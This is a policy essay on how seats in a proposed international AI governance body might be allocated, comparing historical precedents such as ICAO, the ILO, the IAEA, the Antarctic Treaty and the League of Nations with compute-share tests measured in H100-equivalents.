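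ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026) lists the candidates since 1947, and the lists imply that countries have lost top places. In 1971, soon after the Soviet Union joined, ten states stood for nine places. Australia must have lost, since it then appears on the ballot for the second group. In 1973 the Netherlands was the only candidate for an additional top place. A year later, eleven states, including Australia, stood for ten places, and the Netherlands dropped to the ballot for the second group. The Netherlands was close to the cutoff and got fewer votes than the other candidates. Its aviation is unlikely to have declined much in a year.

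China had an easier route to the top group. It stood in the second group from 1974 to 2001 and moved to the first in 2004, when the Assembly raised the number of top places from ten to eleven, so no other state had to leave. ICAO's *Council States 2025-2028* lists only ten states in the top group, because Russia, which lost its place after invading Ukraine, again failed to win a majority.

The convention of the IMO, the UN agency for shipping, sets the number of places on its Council. The IMO's Assembly elects ten states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services, ten others with the largest interest in seaborne trade, and 20 more that have special maritime interests and whose election ensures that all major regions are represented. An "interest" in shipping could mean ships registered, ships owned, cargo carried or money earned, and voters can use whichever measure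 they like. In December 2023 Russia lost its place in the shipping group, while Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registries, won one.

The IMO once had a rule that was much closer to a numerical test. Its original convention required at least eight of the 14 seats on its Maritime Safety Committee to go to "the largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the Assembly did not elect Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage. Opponents of their election argued that most of those ships belonged to foreigners who had registered them there for convenience. In 1960 the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to five, that "largest" referred to registered tonnage and that the Assembly had not formed the committee properly. The members later opened the committee to every state.

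### The ILO: a fixed list with a right of appeal

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international labour standards, shares power between governments, employers and workers. Governments hold 28 of the 56 seats on its Governing Body. Ten of those seats go to the members of chief industrial importance, which the Governing Body selects with no fixed date for doing so. Every three years, delegates from the other governments elect members to the remaining 18 government seats.

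The ILO's constitution gives states that are denied a place two protections that the IAEA and ICAO rules lack. An impartial committee must consider the selection before the Governing Body decides, and any member can appeal to the full conference. The decision stands during an appeal, so a state cannot keep its place merely by contesting its removal.

India won the first major dispute over the International Labour Organization's list of states of chief industrial importance. The organisers left India off the original list of eight in 1919, and it protested. In 1922 the Council of the League of Nations, which then had the final say, settled on a list that included India, Canada and Belgium but dropped Switzerland. Canada and Belgium have since lost their places. Today's ten are Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

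The ILO is the clearest evidence that a vague test can remove states whose relative importance has fallen. The fixed number of places probably helped, because members could not promote one state without demoting another. Abolishing the ten reserved places has been harder. An amendment adopted in 1986 would do so, but at least five of the ten states holding them must ratify it, and it was still not in force in 2025.

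### The Antarctic Treaty: founders stay, others qualify

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves decisions for a class of members called consultative parties, not a small council. The 12 original signatories are consultative parties whatever they do in Antarctica. A country that joins later is one only "during such time as" it conducts substantial research there, such as by setting up a scientific station or sending an expedition. The consultative parties decide by consensus whether an applicant has done enough. Poland was the first to qualify, in 1977, and 16 more countries followed by 2014.

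The rules require later members to keep qualifying, but none has lost its status. The founders are exempt, which can look odd. Belgium, a founder, had no Antarctic station between 1967 and 2009 but kept its full say in decisions, while other countries with active programmes had to qualify.

Applicants also used the treaty's examples as a guide to what to build. Several put stations within a few kilometres of each other on King George Island, one of the easiest parts of Antarctica to reach. Some of the science there was no doubt good, but a country that mainly wanted a vote had little reason to go anywhere harder. The word "substantial" has also been interpreted flexibly enough to admit a country that hadn't built a station. The Netherlands qualified in 1990 on the strength of research at Poland's.

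Because admission requires consensus, any consultative party to the Antarctic Treaty can keep a newcomer out for reasons unrelated to research. At their 2024 meeting in Kochi, India, the parties could not agree to admit either Canada or Belarus. Canada has studied the polar regions for decades, so the quality of its science is unlikely to have been the obstacle.

### Judgement or numbers?

When a membership test relies on judgement, a body can adapt to changes that the test's drafters didn't foresee. No one had to redefine "chief importance in air transport" when Chinese aviation grew, or "chief industrial importance" when railways and coal began to matter less. The same freedom let the IAEA's Board prefer Egypt to South Africa because of apartheid, even though the rule concerned nuclear technology. Many people would defend that decision, but a government considering whether to accept inspections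 in return for a seat would have to consider that it could lose the seat for an unrelated reason.

Selection by judgement also tends to favour sitting members, especially when they do the judging. Members of the IAEA Board designate their own successors and have repeatedly picked themselves. Under ICAO's secret ballot, the states near the cutoff have changed more often, though the largest aviation states have usually kept their seats. Who applies the criteria seems to matter at least as much as how they are worded.

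With a numerical test, every state would know in advance what it had to do to qualify. Spain proposed one for the IAEA in 1982. Designated seats would go to the members with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, as verified by the agency, and the number of seats would rise with the agency's membership. Spain expected 20 states to qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987.

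The formula didn't settle the political argument. Under Spain's 1985 version, which had 44 seats, Western Europe would have held seven of the 20 designated seats, compared with four of 12 in 1973. Chile complained, correctly, that Latin America's relative representation would fall, from six guaranteed seats of 35 (17%) to seven of 44 (16%). The Soviet Union saw no justification for such a radical change, and the proposal failed. The formula was easier to oppose because governments could work out its effect on their own region before they voted.

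Later attempts made no more progress. In 1988 an IAEA working group described six ways of distributing seats: by number of member states, population, nuclear power development, research capability, production of source materials or financial contribution. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. Another group, set up in 1995, found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. Mayhew found no comparable attempt since.

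Numerical criteria also change behaviour. Tonnage was easy to count, but owners could move it from one country's register to another's by filing papers, without moving a shipyard, a crew or a head office. A threshold based on compute would raise the same question of whether a data centre counts for the country where it stands or the country whose company controls it. Still, a numerical rule can help a weak state. Liberia could go to court and win because the rule was definite enough to enforce, which it could hardly have done under "largest interest".

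### Where the regional seats fit

Reserved places tend to go to rich countries, so each of the four elected bodies combines them with other seats. The IAEA designates the most advanced state in any region the top ten don't cover, and it divides its elected seats among regions. ICAO and the IMO have a separate category of seats for regional representation, for states that haven't won a place on importance. When ICAO's top group had an empty seat in 2022 and 2025, the Assembly moved it to the regional category. The ICAO Council also recommended filling all four seats created in June 2026 from that category, at an election scheduled for 20 November. The ILO balances its ten reserved places with 18 elected government places, on which the ten leading states have no vote.

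A general promise of regional balance can fail. When the IAEA began, some governments believed they had a gentlemen's agreement that Africa and the Middle East would receive a second elected seat. But in 1957 the General Conference didn't elect Morocco, the second candidate from those regions. In 1961 it again elected no African state, at the same session that approved an amendment reserving three seats for Africa and the Middle East. The Board tried to make up for this by inviting Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which a few members called "second-class membership". The guarantee became binding only when the amendment took effect in 1963.

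States must still wait their turn for a regional seat. Pakistan calculated in 1977 that a state in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia sat on the IAEA Board about once every nine years, compared with intervals of less than six years elsewhere. ICAO members have partly addressed this problem through rotation agreements, under which neighbouring countries share a seat and can put their own nationals on its delegation.

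An IAEA member must belong to a regional group to win an elected seat, and the groups decide whom to admit. Kazakhstan spent about three decades trying to join one. In 2025 it announced that it would stand against the Philippines for a Far East seat, and after intensive negotiations the group admitted it. Twelve members still have no group. One of the hardest cases is Israel, which Arab states refused to accept into the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace. An amendment adopted in 1999 would place every member in a region, but by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 states had accepted it.

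### An IAEA-style rule for AI

The IAEA's formula would be easy to adapt to frontier AI:

> Each year the outgoing Board shall designate as members the five states most advanced in frontier AI technology, including the production of advanced chips, and the most advanced state in each region listed in the annex in which none of those five is located. The General Conference of all member states shall elect eight more members for two-year terms, with due regard to equitable representation of those regions.

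Suppose the annex listed Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, Europe, and the Middle East, and the Board chose the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and South Korea as its top five. It would then add one state from Africa and one from the Middle East. With the eight elected members, the group would have 15 seats.

States would argue longest over the meaning of "most advanced". The United States and China would qualify on almost any reading, but the other three places would depend on what the Board chose to measure. France could cite Mistral's models, and Britain could cite Google DeepMind, which is based in London, though rivals would reply that an American company owns it. A Gulf state with huge data centres might claim a place because it runs other countries' models. States would again demand proof, as Egypt did, and a developer may not want foreign governments to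 see its best evidence.

The phrase "including the production of advanced chips" would help South Korea and, if it counts as a state, Taiwan. The Dutch government would want "production" to include ASML's chipmaking machines. The United States would probably ask whether designing a chip counts as producing it, since its companies design the leading chips but have most of them made abroad. The word "states" would reopen the dispute over Taiwan's status, and EU governments might want the Union to have its own seat.

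Letting the outgoing Board designate members of the next one gives the first members great power over who serves later. It also leaves open who picks the first Board. The IAEA used a preparatory commission for this, so a state that wanted a designated seat had good reason to get onto the commission. Excluded countries would probably ask for the General Conference to make the designations, or at least for a right of appeal like the ILO's.

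If membership is fixed at five, a new power can enter only by pushing another out. The IAEA and ICAO made room for China by adding a place. A group meant to stay small can't do this often, and the state ranked fifth would resist any fixed limit that put its own place at risk.

Brazil would object to the annex because, if the Americas form one region, the United States already covers it and no Latin American country gets a designated place. Splitting the region in two would probably give Brazil a seat. Israel and Turkey would need to know which region they belonged to, and the rule doesn't specify who decides. African governments, remembering the IAEA elections of 1961 and 1962, would have good reason to replace "due regard" with a fixed number of seats.

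## Can compute capacity decide who gets a seat?

"Most advanced" is a weak criterion because nobody has to prove it. Compute seems the natural replacement because inspectors can count it. A state might hold a seat for as long as it had at least 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. On current figures, the United States would qualify easily, and China would be almost exactly at the threshold. China's seat would depend on how the group measured chips and whether it credited them to the state that hosts them, the state whose company owns them, or the state whose companies use them.

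### Choosing a unit

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which it sets at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. For example, 40,000 chips that are each 2.5 times as fast as an H100 count as 100,000 H100-equivalents. The draft also gives the H100 a "total processing performance" of 15,824, its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits (989 × 16). US export rules use this same measure, so officials and companies already have practice with it.

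Most of the available country figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and use a slightly different unit. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, Epoch compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Many AI chips are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and for these the two methods agree. A chip that speeds up less at 8 bits scores lower under Epoch's method.

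Both methods ignore memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for running a trained model (inference). Epoch's separate inference index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the world's stock of chips grew 4.6-fold on that index but 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit operations, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips made up 73% of the stock on the inference index and 50% in peak 8-bit operations.

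The choice between peak speed and inference capacity as the measure could reverse a ranking of states. Epoch's model gives Nvidia's GB300 eight times the inference capacity of the older H200, but its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. If one state had 100,000 H200s and another had 20,000 GB300s, the first would lead by two to one on peak speed, and the second would lead by 60% on inference. The inference index is also less settled. In a test with one AI model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

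Power capacity is easier to check from outside, since a large data centre needs a grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But each megawatt supports more computing every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that performance per watt in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, a data centre with chips five years newer does more than four times as much computing on the same electricity.

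A third option is to compare each country's largest cluster, which shows whether it could carry out one enormous training run. China would fare worse on this measure than on total capacity. Its national total is roughly 14% of the American one, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. A cluster test would also need a rule for linked sites, because developers may increasingly spread training across several locations as power runs short. Scher and colleagues would treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work together over a network.

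A national total in H100-equivalents seems the best of these measures for deciding who gets a seat. It gives more weight to better chips, and a state can't change it by dividing one site into two.

### The newest national figures

Epoch's most recent country estimates, published on 27 October 2026, are based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. Epoch estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. The remaining 18% or so went to all other countries combined.

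The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's data, puts it at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. It puts China's share slightly below 10% for the whole period, although China received 18% of the chips. Counting chips without adjusting for speed would almost double China's share.

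Pilz and colleagues found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance in their dataset of AI supercomputers and China had 15%, while Britain, Germany and Japan had become marginal. China's share is a third lower in the estimate for 19 months later, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different methods and the older dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. China's share in the older dataset had risen from about 20% to 40% before falling to 15%, and gaps in the data may explain some of that movement.

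Lists of individual sites are incomplete too. In July 2026, Epoch AI's list of more than 60 large data centres, operating or under construction, totalled about 12 million H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was roughly 27% of deployed AI compute, and that only three of the top 60 sites were in China. Epoch's sales data cover more, but they include only five chip designers, and Epoch warns that chips may take time to come online after delivery.

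The Chinese figures are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures as lower bounds, because the figures cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, made two independent estimates, one from chip supply and the other from the needs of Chinese AI models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk was confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude.

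Smuggled chips alone could decide whether China passed a test set at 10% of world compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. It made the estimate in two ways, by tracing chips that left legitimate supply chains and by looking at the market for them inside China. Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025, which implies a total near 20 million. The smuggled chips would then be between 1.5% and 8% of world compute.

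Some published rankings are much worse. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, but in January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* still reported just over 15 million for the whole world. A chart on Voronoi places the United Arab Emirates second with 23 million from about 188,000 chips, which would make each chip as fast as about 120 H100s. The ranking most likely counted data centres that had not been built. Epoch's 2025 list of sites includes two planned Emirati projects, rated at 20 million and 2.5 million, and the smaller is part of the larger.

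### Host, owner or user?

A chip can stand in one country, belong to a company from a second and do work for a company from a third. Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that users can connect from elsewhere. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find a similar split between location and ownership throughout the industry. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one recorded activity takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam has four activities on its territory, while its own companies hold one position. Liu and Turobov add that neither an activity's location nor a company's headquarters is enough to establish that the government has control.

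Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as the owner of Stargate UAE, a data centre planned for Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI as its user. The Emirati company G42 is responsible for building the surrounding campus, which it would operate with several US companies. At its full size of one gigawatt, the data centre might have computing power equivalent to 2.5 million H100 chips, though Epoch calls this a very rough guess.

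Suppose it had been running at the end of 2025, when it would have made up about 11% of world compute:

- Under a host rule, the UAE gets all 2.5 million and passes a 10% test with this one site.
- Under an owner rule, the United States gets all of them and the UAE gets none.
- Under a user rule, the United States again gets all of them, because OpenAI is American. If G42 rented a fifth of the chips, the UAE would get 500,000, or about 2% of the world total.

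Each of these answers misses some of the control that governments have in practice. The UAE could cut the electricity or seize the building, but couldn't easily replace the chips. The US government could refuse to license new ones. OpenAI could move its work to another site and leave the UAE with idle machines. The owner rule would also have to specify which owner counts, since one company may own the building and another the chips.

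For China, the three rules could mean the difference between keeping and losing a seat.

| Rule | Estimate of China's share | Would China pass a 10% test? |
|---|---|---|
| Host | About 10% of compute supplied since 2022 | Too close to call |
| Owner | Just over 5% at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | No |
| User | Perhaps 12%, with rented chips abroad added to those in China | Probably |

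The first two estimates are Epoch's. The third is a rough calculation based on ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which estimated in November 2026 that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad. If the other four-fifths is in China and makes up 10% of the world's total, adding the rentals brings China's share to 12.5%. These inputs are unstable, since ChinaTalk had put the rented portion at more than a third in April.

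Much of that rented capacity is in Johor, Malaysia. Three sites there hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. A rule that credits compute to the host country would reward Malaysia for these sites, even though its companies may use very little of the capacity. If the rule credited the user instead, China would be rewarded for chips that another government could inspect or shut down.

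The United States does well under all three rules. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71% of world compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But ownership is a poor guide to who builds frontier models, because most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's usable compute rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, and an owner rule would credit much of it to the companies OpenAI rented from. This doesn't change the American total when those companies are also American, but it would if OpenAI rented from G42.

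A user rule comes closest to identifying the states whose developers a cap would restrain. It is also the hardest to apply, because inspectors would need to see private contracts, identify the customers behind intermediaries, and define a user. If a Brazilian hospital uses ChatGPT and a data centre in Texas runs the model, the user could be the hospital or OpenAI. New US export rules handle a similar problem by tracing the customer to the headquarters of its ultimate parent company.

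Awarding seats to the states that host data centres is the most practical rule. A company can move its headquarters on paper, as shipowners moved tonnage between national registers, but it can't move a gigawatt data centre that way. Inspectors also need the host's permission to enter. The rule's main fault is that it would give seats to states with little control over how the data centres are used, so it would work better with a second condition, such as proof that the host government can order the operator to stop a training run.

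### Could EU members pool their compute?

The United States has 72% of compute within its borders and China has 10%, which leaves 18% for all other countries. EU members would together need more than half of that remainder to meet a 10% threshold. A 5% threshold is more plausible, since it would require a little over a quarter. Pooling would help EU members much more under a host rule, which would let them count American companies' data centres in Ireland or Germany, than under an owner rule, which would not.

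Pooling would require rules against double counting. If France's chips helped the EU to qualify, France shouldn't be able to use them again for a seat of its own. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization offers a partial precedent. The EU is a member alongside its member states, and on any given matter either the EU votes or they do. A similar arrangement for AI would force EU governments to settle who represents data centres that national authorities regulate and private companies own.

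Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, gives another reason to build a large shared stock of compute. If a continent owned a meaningful share of the world's compute, foreign governments and companies would hesitate to restrict its access to AI models. The argument is weaker for a continent that imports its chips, because the exporter can still restrict future shipments.

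### How quickly a state could qualify

Large sites can appear within a year or two. In 2025 Colossus 2 was a plan for 550,000 chips, with the first due online within weeks. By November 2026 it was the largest AI data centre in the world. Sites in Johor and in Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. That is a quarter of ChinaTalk's earlier estimate for all of China.

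National projects elsewhere are larger but less certain. Epoch's 2025 list classes them all as planned. Epoch inferred most of their capacities from power and guessed some of their completion dates.

| Project | Planned power | Rough capacity in H100-equivalents | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, southwest cluster | 3 GW | 5.1 million | 2028 |
| Stargate UAE, full size | 1 GW | 2.5 million | 2029 |
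| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | 0.5 GW | 1.5 million | 2030 |
| Fluidstack campus, France | 1 GW | 1.3 million | 2028 |
| Reliance, India | 1 GW | 1.1 million | 2027 |

Epoch's capacity estimates for the three one-gigawatt projects differ widely because it expects later sites to use better chips, which is another reason not to award seats by electrical power. The first stage of HUMAIN's project was to have 18,000 GB300 chips, a small fraction of the planned total. A seat test should therefore count only chips that are installed and running, since otherwise a government could qualify by announcing a project it has not built.

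Even a completed project may not raise a country's share for long. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025, while their power needs grew 2.0 times. A state that matched the leader and then built nothing would have 40% of the leader's performance and 50% of its power a year later. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total stock has grown faster still, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a state with 10% of world compute that kept all its chips running but received no new ones would have only 3% after a year and would have lost its seat.

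Money alone doesn't guarantee those new chips. The US think tank CNAS (2026) says chip production is limiting construction in 2026 and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. War can also slow projects. In April, during the war in Iran, Epoch thought a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI but probably wouldn't derail construction worldwide.

### Who controls the supply?

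Four of the five chip designers Epoch tracks are American. The fifth, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and its share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Most states could therefore pass a compute test only if the US government let them buy enough chips.

The US can use its control over chip exports to restrict which customers data centres abroad serve. Under an interim Department of Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies with Chinese parents more than a small amount of compute. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the department adds up the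 capacity of linked data centres, so a provider can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Existing providers must obtain licences within 90 days or face future export restrictions, ChinaTalk reports.

The same rule requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, even when the buyer has no Chinese customers. The department says chips sent to these countries are more likely to be diverted to China. It might also downgrade the export status of governments that tolerate evasion. Malaysia could therefore lose capacity both because its tenants are Chinese and because traders elsewhere in the country broke the rules.

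Companies had already begun to withdraw. In early November, after US officials expressed concern, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to China's Tencent. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the Commerce Department had returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk estimates that those chips would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented pool.

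The rule's eventual effect is uncertain. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks would delay the country's supply of frontier compute by just over a month as of the end of 2028. The model assumes enforcement that may not happen. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, and this exemption could become a large loophole. As written, the rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. It is open for public comment until 18 January 2027.

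One prospective member can reduce another's score on a compute test. Export controls rarely remove chips that are already in place, but they can stop a country from keeping up with growth in world compute, and cancelled leases can reduce a user's total almost immediately. The test would therefore give the United States influence over who qualifies, even if the agreement gave it no formal say in admissions. China would have a strong reason to refuse such a test, or to insist that members stop using export controls against states close to the threshold.

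Governments could reduce the problem by averaging several years of data. That would protect a state from one cancelled lease, but it would also keep new builders out for longer. The rules on reassigning seats should cover how often to recount and what happens when a state falls short.

### What compute leaves out

Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a compute threshold is a proxy for capability. Regulators often learn what a model can do only after a developer has trained it, but they can know beforehand how much compute the run will use. Belfield's certification plan depends on controlling access to chips, and he assumes that larger training runs will continue to produce better models. He thinks his proposals would be much less compelling if that stopped being true, or if better algorithms or distributed training made large clusters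 less important.

Better algorithms are already weakening the link between compute and capability. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to become more capable, potentially much more, as methods and data improve. A country with excellent researchers and modest compute could therefore matter more than its share of chips suggests. Those researchers can also move abroad faster than a data centre can.

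National totals also include a lot of computing that has little to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI found that the top laboratories used little of the world's AI compute, though their share is growing. A state could qualify with chips that rank videos on social media. Counting only the compute used to train frontier models would partly solve this problem. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch's database of notable models and each developer's country, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Training compute is a more relevant measure but even harder to verify, because developers disclose little about their training runs.

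Countries that make chips may have few of them running at home. The supply chain that Liu and Turobov describe has 14 layers and 137 elements, from raw materials to packaging and networking hardware. A membership test based on compute capacity would not count the Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories that every large cluster depends on. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, a difference that comparing their chip stocks wouldn't show.

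A state can also obtain a model without training it. Developers can download openly released models, train their own on another system's answers (distillation), or steal the files that contain a trained model. According to ChinaTalk, these methods probably make the gap between Chinese and American models narrower than the gap in compute. But a government that wanted millions of people or agents to use a stolen model would still need the compute to run it.

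### Hiding chips and inflating totals

Trade records suggest that large quantities of hardware can escape an official count. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though trade statistics can disagree for other reasons.

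A compute test for seats would tempt governments to overstate their capacity rather than hide it. A government just below the threshold might declare old or broken chips, count chips still in boxes, or arrange for a foreign company to install a cluster shortly before the count. Inspectors should find this easier to catch than smuggling, because they can ask to see and test each site the government declares, whereas smuggled chips may be in data centres they don't know about.

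Using a single declaration for seats, inspections and the training cap might therefore help. A chip would count towards a seat only if the state also opened it to inspection and applied the group's training cap to it. A state that inflated its total would then take on more obligations, and one that hid chips would put its seat at risk. This would work best on states near the threshold, because a state as far above it as the United States could conceal millions of H100-equivalents and still qualify.

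### Why chips may still be the best available measure

Belfield argues for using compute because few companies are involved and their products are visible. Frontier training needs huge, expensive buildings and a regular supply of advanced chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each sensitive nuclear good that suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Scher and colleagues add that inspectors can combine factory records with power monitoring, whistleblower reports and state intelligence. There is no comparable way to count ideas or measure a research team's skill.

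This is a good argument for counting chips, but the count would still have wide margins of error. Even so, it can distinguish the United States from every other country and, with less confidence, place China second. It can't reliably distinguish a state with 10% from one with 9%, or be used to decide whether South Korea, France or the UAE should get a third seat. A group that wanted only the largest powers could use compute as its main test if it set the threshold well away from any likely member's share. Under the host rule, a threshold of about 5% would be safer for China than 10%, but under the owner rule China's share would be very close to 5%.

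## Should seats be permanent or rotating?

A state that qualifies for a seat, either by its share of world compute or by the judgement of other members, could keep it indefinitely or pass it to another state after a few years. The choice affects who votes, how many governments learn the group's secrets, and how many members remember its earlier decisions. The League of Nations Council and the UN Security Council both combined permanent members with elected ones, and governments fought over the permanent seats in both.

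### Why make a seat permanent?

Some states are indispensable to the group. Without the United States, for example, it couldn't inspect most of the world's AI chips. If every seat had a two-year term and no state could serve two terms in a row, the US would be absent for at least four years in every ten, and the other members could set rules for American companies while it was away. No US government is likely to join under those conditions.

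A permanent seat also gives a government a reason to train specialists, since their knowledge will still be useful in ten years. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change found that many Security Council delegations had no access to professional military advice, although they often took decisions with military consequences, according to Global Policy Forum's *Excerpt of High Level Panel's Report on Threats, Challenges and Change* (2004). The panel wanted the UN's own military adviser and his staff to help these delegations. An AI group could employ technical staff for the same purpose, so expertise alone is a fairly weak reason for permanence.

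Secrecy is a stronger argument for permanent seats. If seven states hold their seats permanently, only those seven governments see the inspectors' findings. With rotating seats, new governments gain access every term, and those that leave still know what they have read.

### Germany's seat and the League crisis of 1926

At the start of 1926, the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had four permanent members: Britain, France, Italy and Japan. Its six elected members were Spain, Uruguay, Brazil, Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Sweden, according to a newspaper report of the time in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925, but the treaties would take effect only when it joined the League. The German government wanted a permanent Council seat in return.

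Hardly anyone disputed Germany's claim to a permanent seat, but it encouraged other states, including Poland, to ask for one too. Spain and Brazil would accept no permanent members besides Germany unless they were included, according to a letter in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy. TIME reported that both governments then told their delegates to veto Germany's seat unless their own countries got permanent seats at the same time. The Council could create a permanent seat only by unanimous vote, so even an elected member could block one, and Brazil blocked Germany's in March 1926. *Brazil and the league council crisis of 1926* (2007) argues that Brazil had been following its own agenda in Geneva for years, although many people assumed that another power was manipulating it.

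In June 1926 Brazil left the League's Council and gave the two years' notice required to leave the League itself, according to The Spectator (1926). Spain announced that it was leaving the Council too, and ratified an amendment on Council elections that the League's Assembly had passed five years earlier. Such amendments needed ratification by every Council member, so Spain had been able to hold up a reform of its own seat.

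Lord Cecil, the British representative, proposed a compromise in which elected members would serve for three years, with a third elected each year. Only Spain and Brazil opposed the plan in committee, according to Papers Past's *Permanent Council Seats*. In September the Council agreed to raise elected seats from six to nine, as Papers Past's *League of Nations* records, and Germany joined a few days later. A retiring member normally had to wait three years before standing again, but the Assembly could waive this rule by a two-thirds vote for up to three of the nine. The Spectator had expected Spain and Poland to settle for these "semi-permanent" seats.

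Poland accepted a semi-permanent seat in 1926 and won re-election until 1938. Spain gave notice that it would leave the League but withdrew the notice in 1928 and returned to the Council with the right to stand again. Brazil left for good that year. Semi-permanent seats therefore satisfied two of the three disappointed claimants. Belgium asked for the same right in 1927 but did not get enough votes, so the right was not granted automatically.

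A permanent seat persuaded Germany to join the League of Nations, but the Nazi government announced its withdrawal seven years later, in October 1933. Japan had given notice that March, and Italy followed in 1937. All three had permanent seats but evidently valued them less than the freedom to rearm or conquer. A permanent seat in an AI group might likewise persuade the US or China to join, but wouldn't stop either from leaving if it came to find a cap on training intolerable.

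The crisis also shows how one new permanent seat can create more claimants. If the founders of an AI group gave the UK a permanent seat, France, Japan and India could each argue for one too. The founders would have a better answer if they had published their criteria beforehand.

### Five names since 1945

The UN Charter names the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and the Republic of China as permanent members of the Security Council. The Council originally had six elected members as well. An amendment that took effect in 1965 added four elected seats, which brought the Council to its present 15 members, but no amendment has added a permanent seat.

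Amending the UN Charter requires the votes of two-thirds of all members in the General Assembly, then ratification by two-thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each of the five can therefore block any amendment, but they don't always do so. When the Assembly approved the Council's enlargement in December 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against it and Britain and the US abstained, but all four had ratified it by August 1965. The enlargement was probably easier to accept because it gave newly independent countries more seats without taking one from any of the five.

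Two permanent seats on the UN Security Council have changed hands without an amendment to the Charter. In 1971 the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing, instead of the one in Taipei, as China's representative, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat. The Charter still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union. In both cases a different government took over an existing member's seat, so neither is a precedent for giving a permanent seat to another state, such as India or Brazil.

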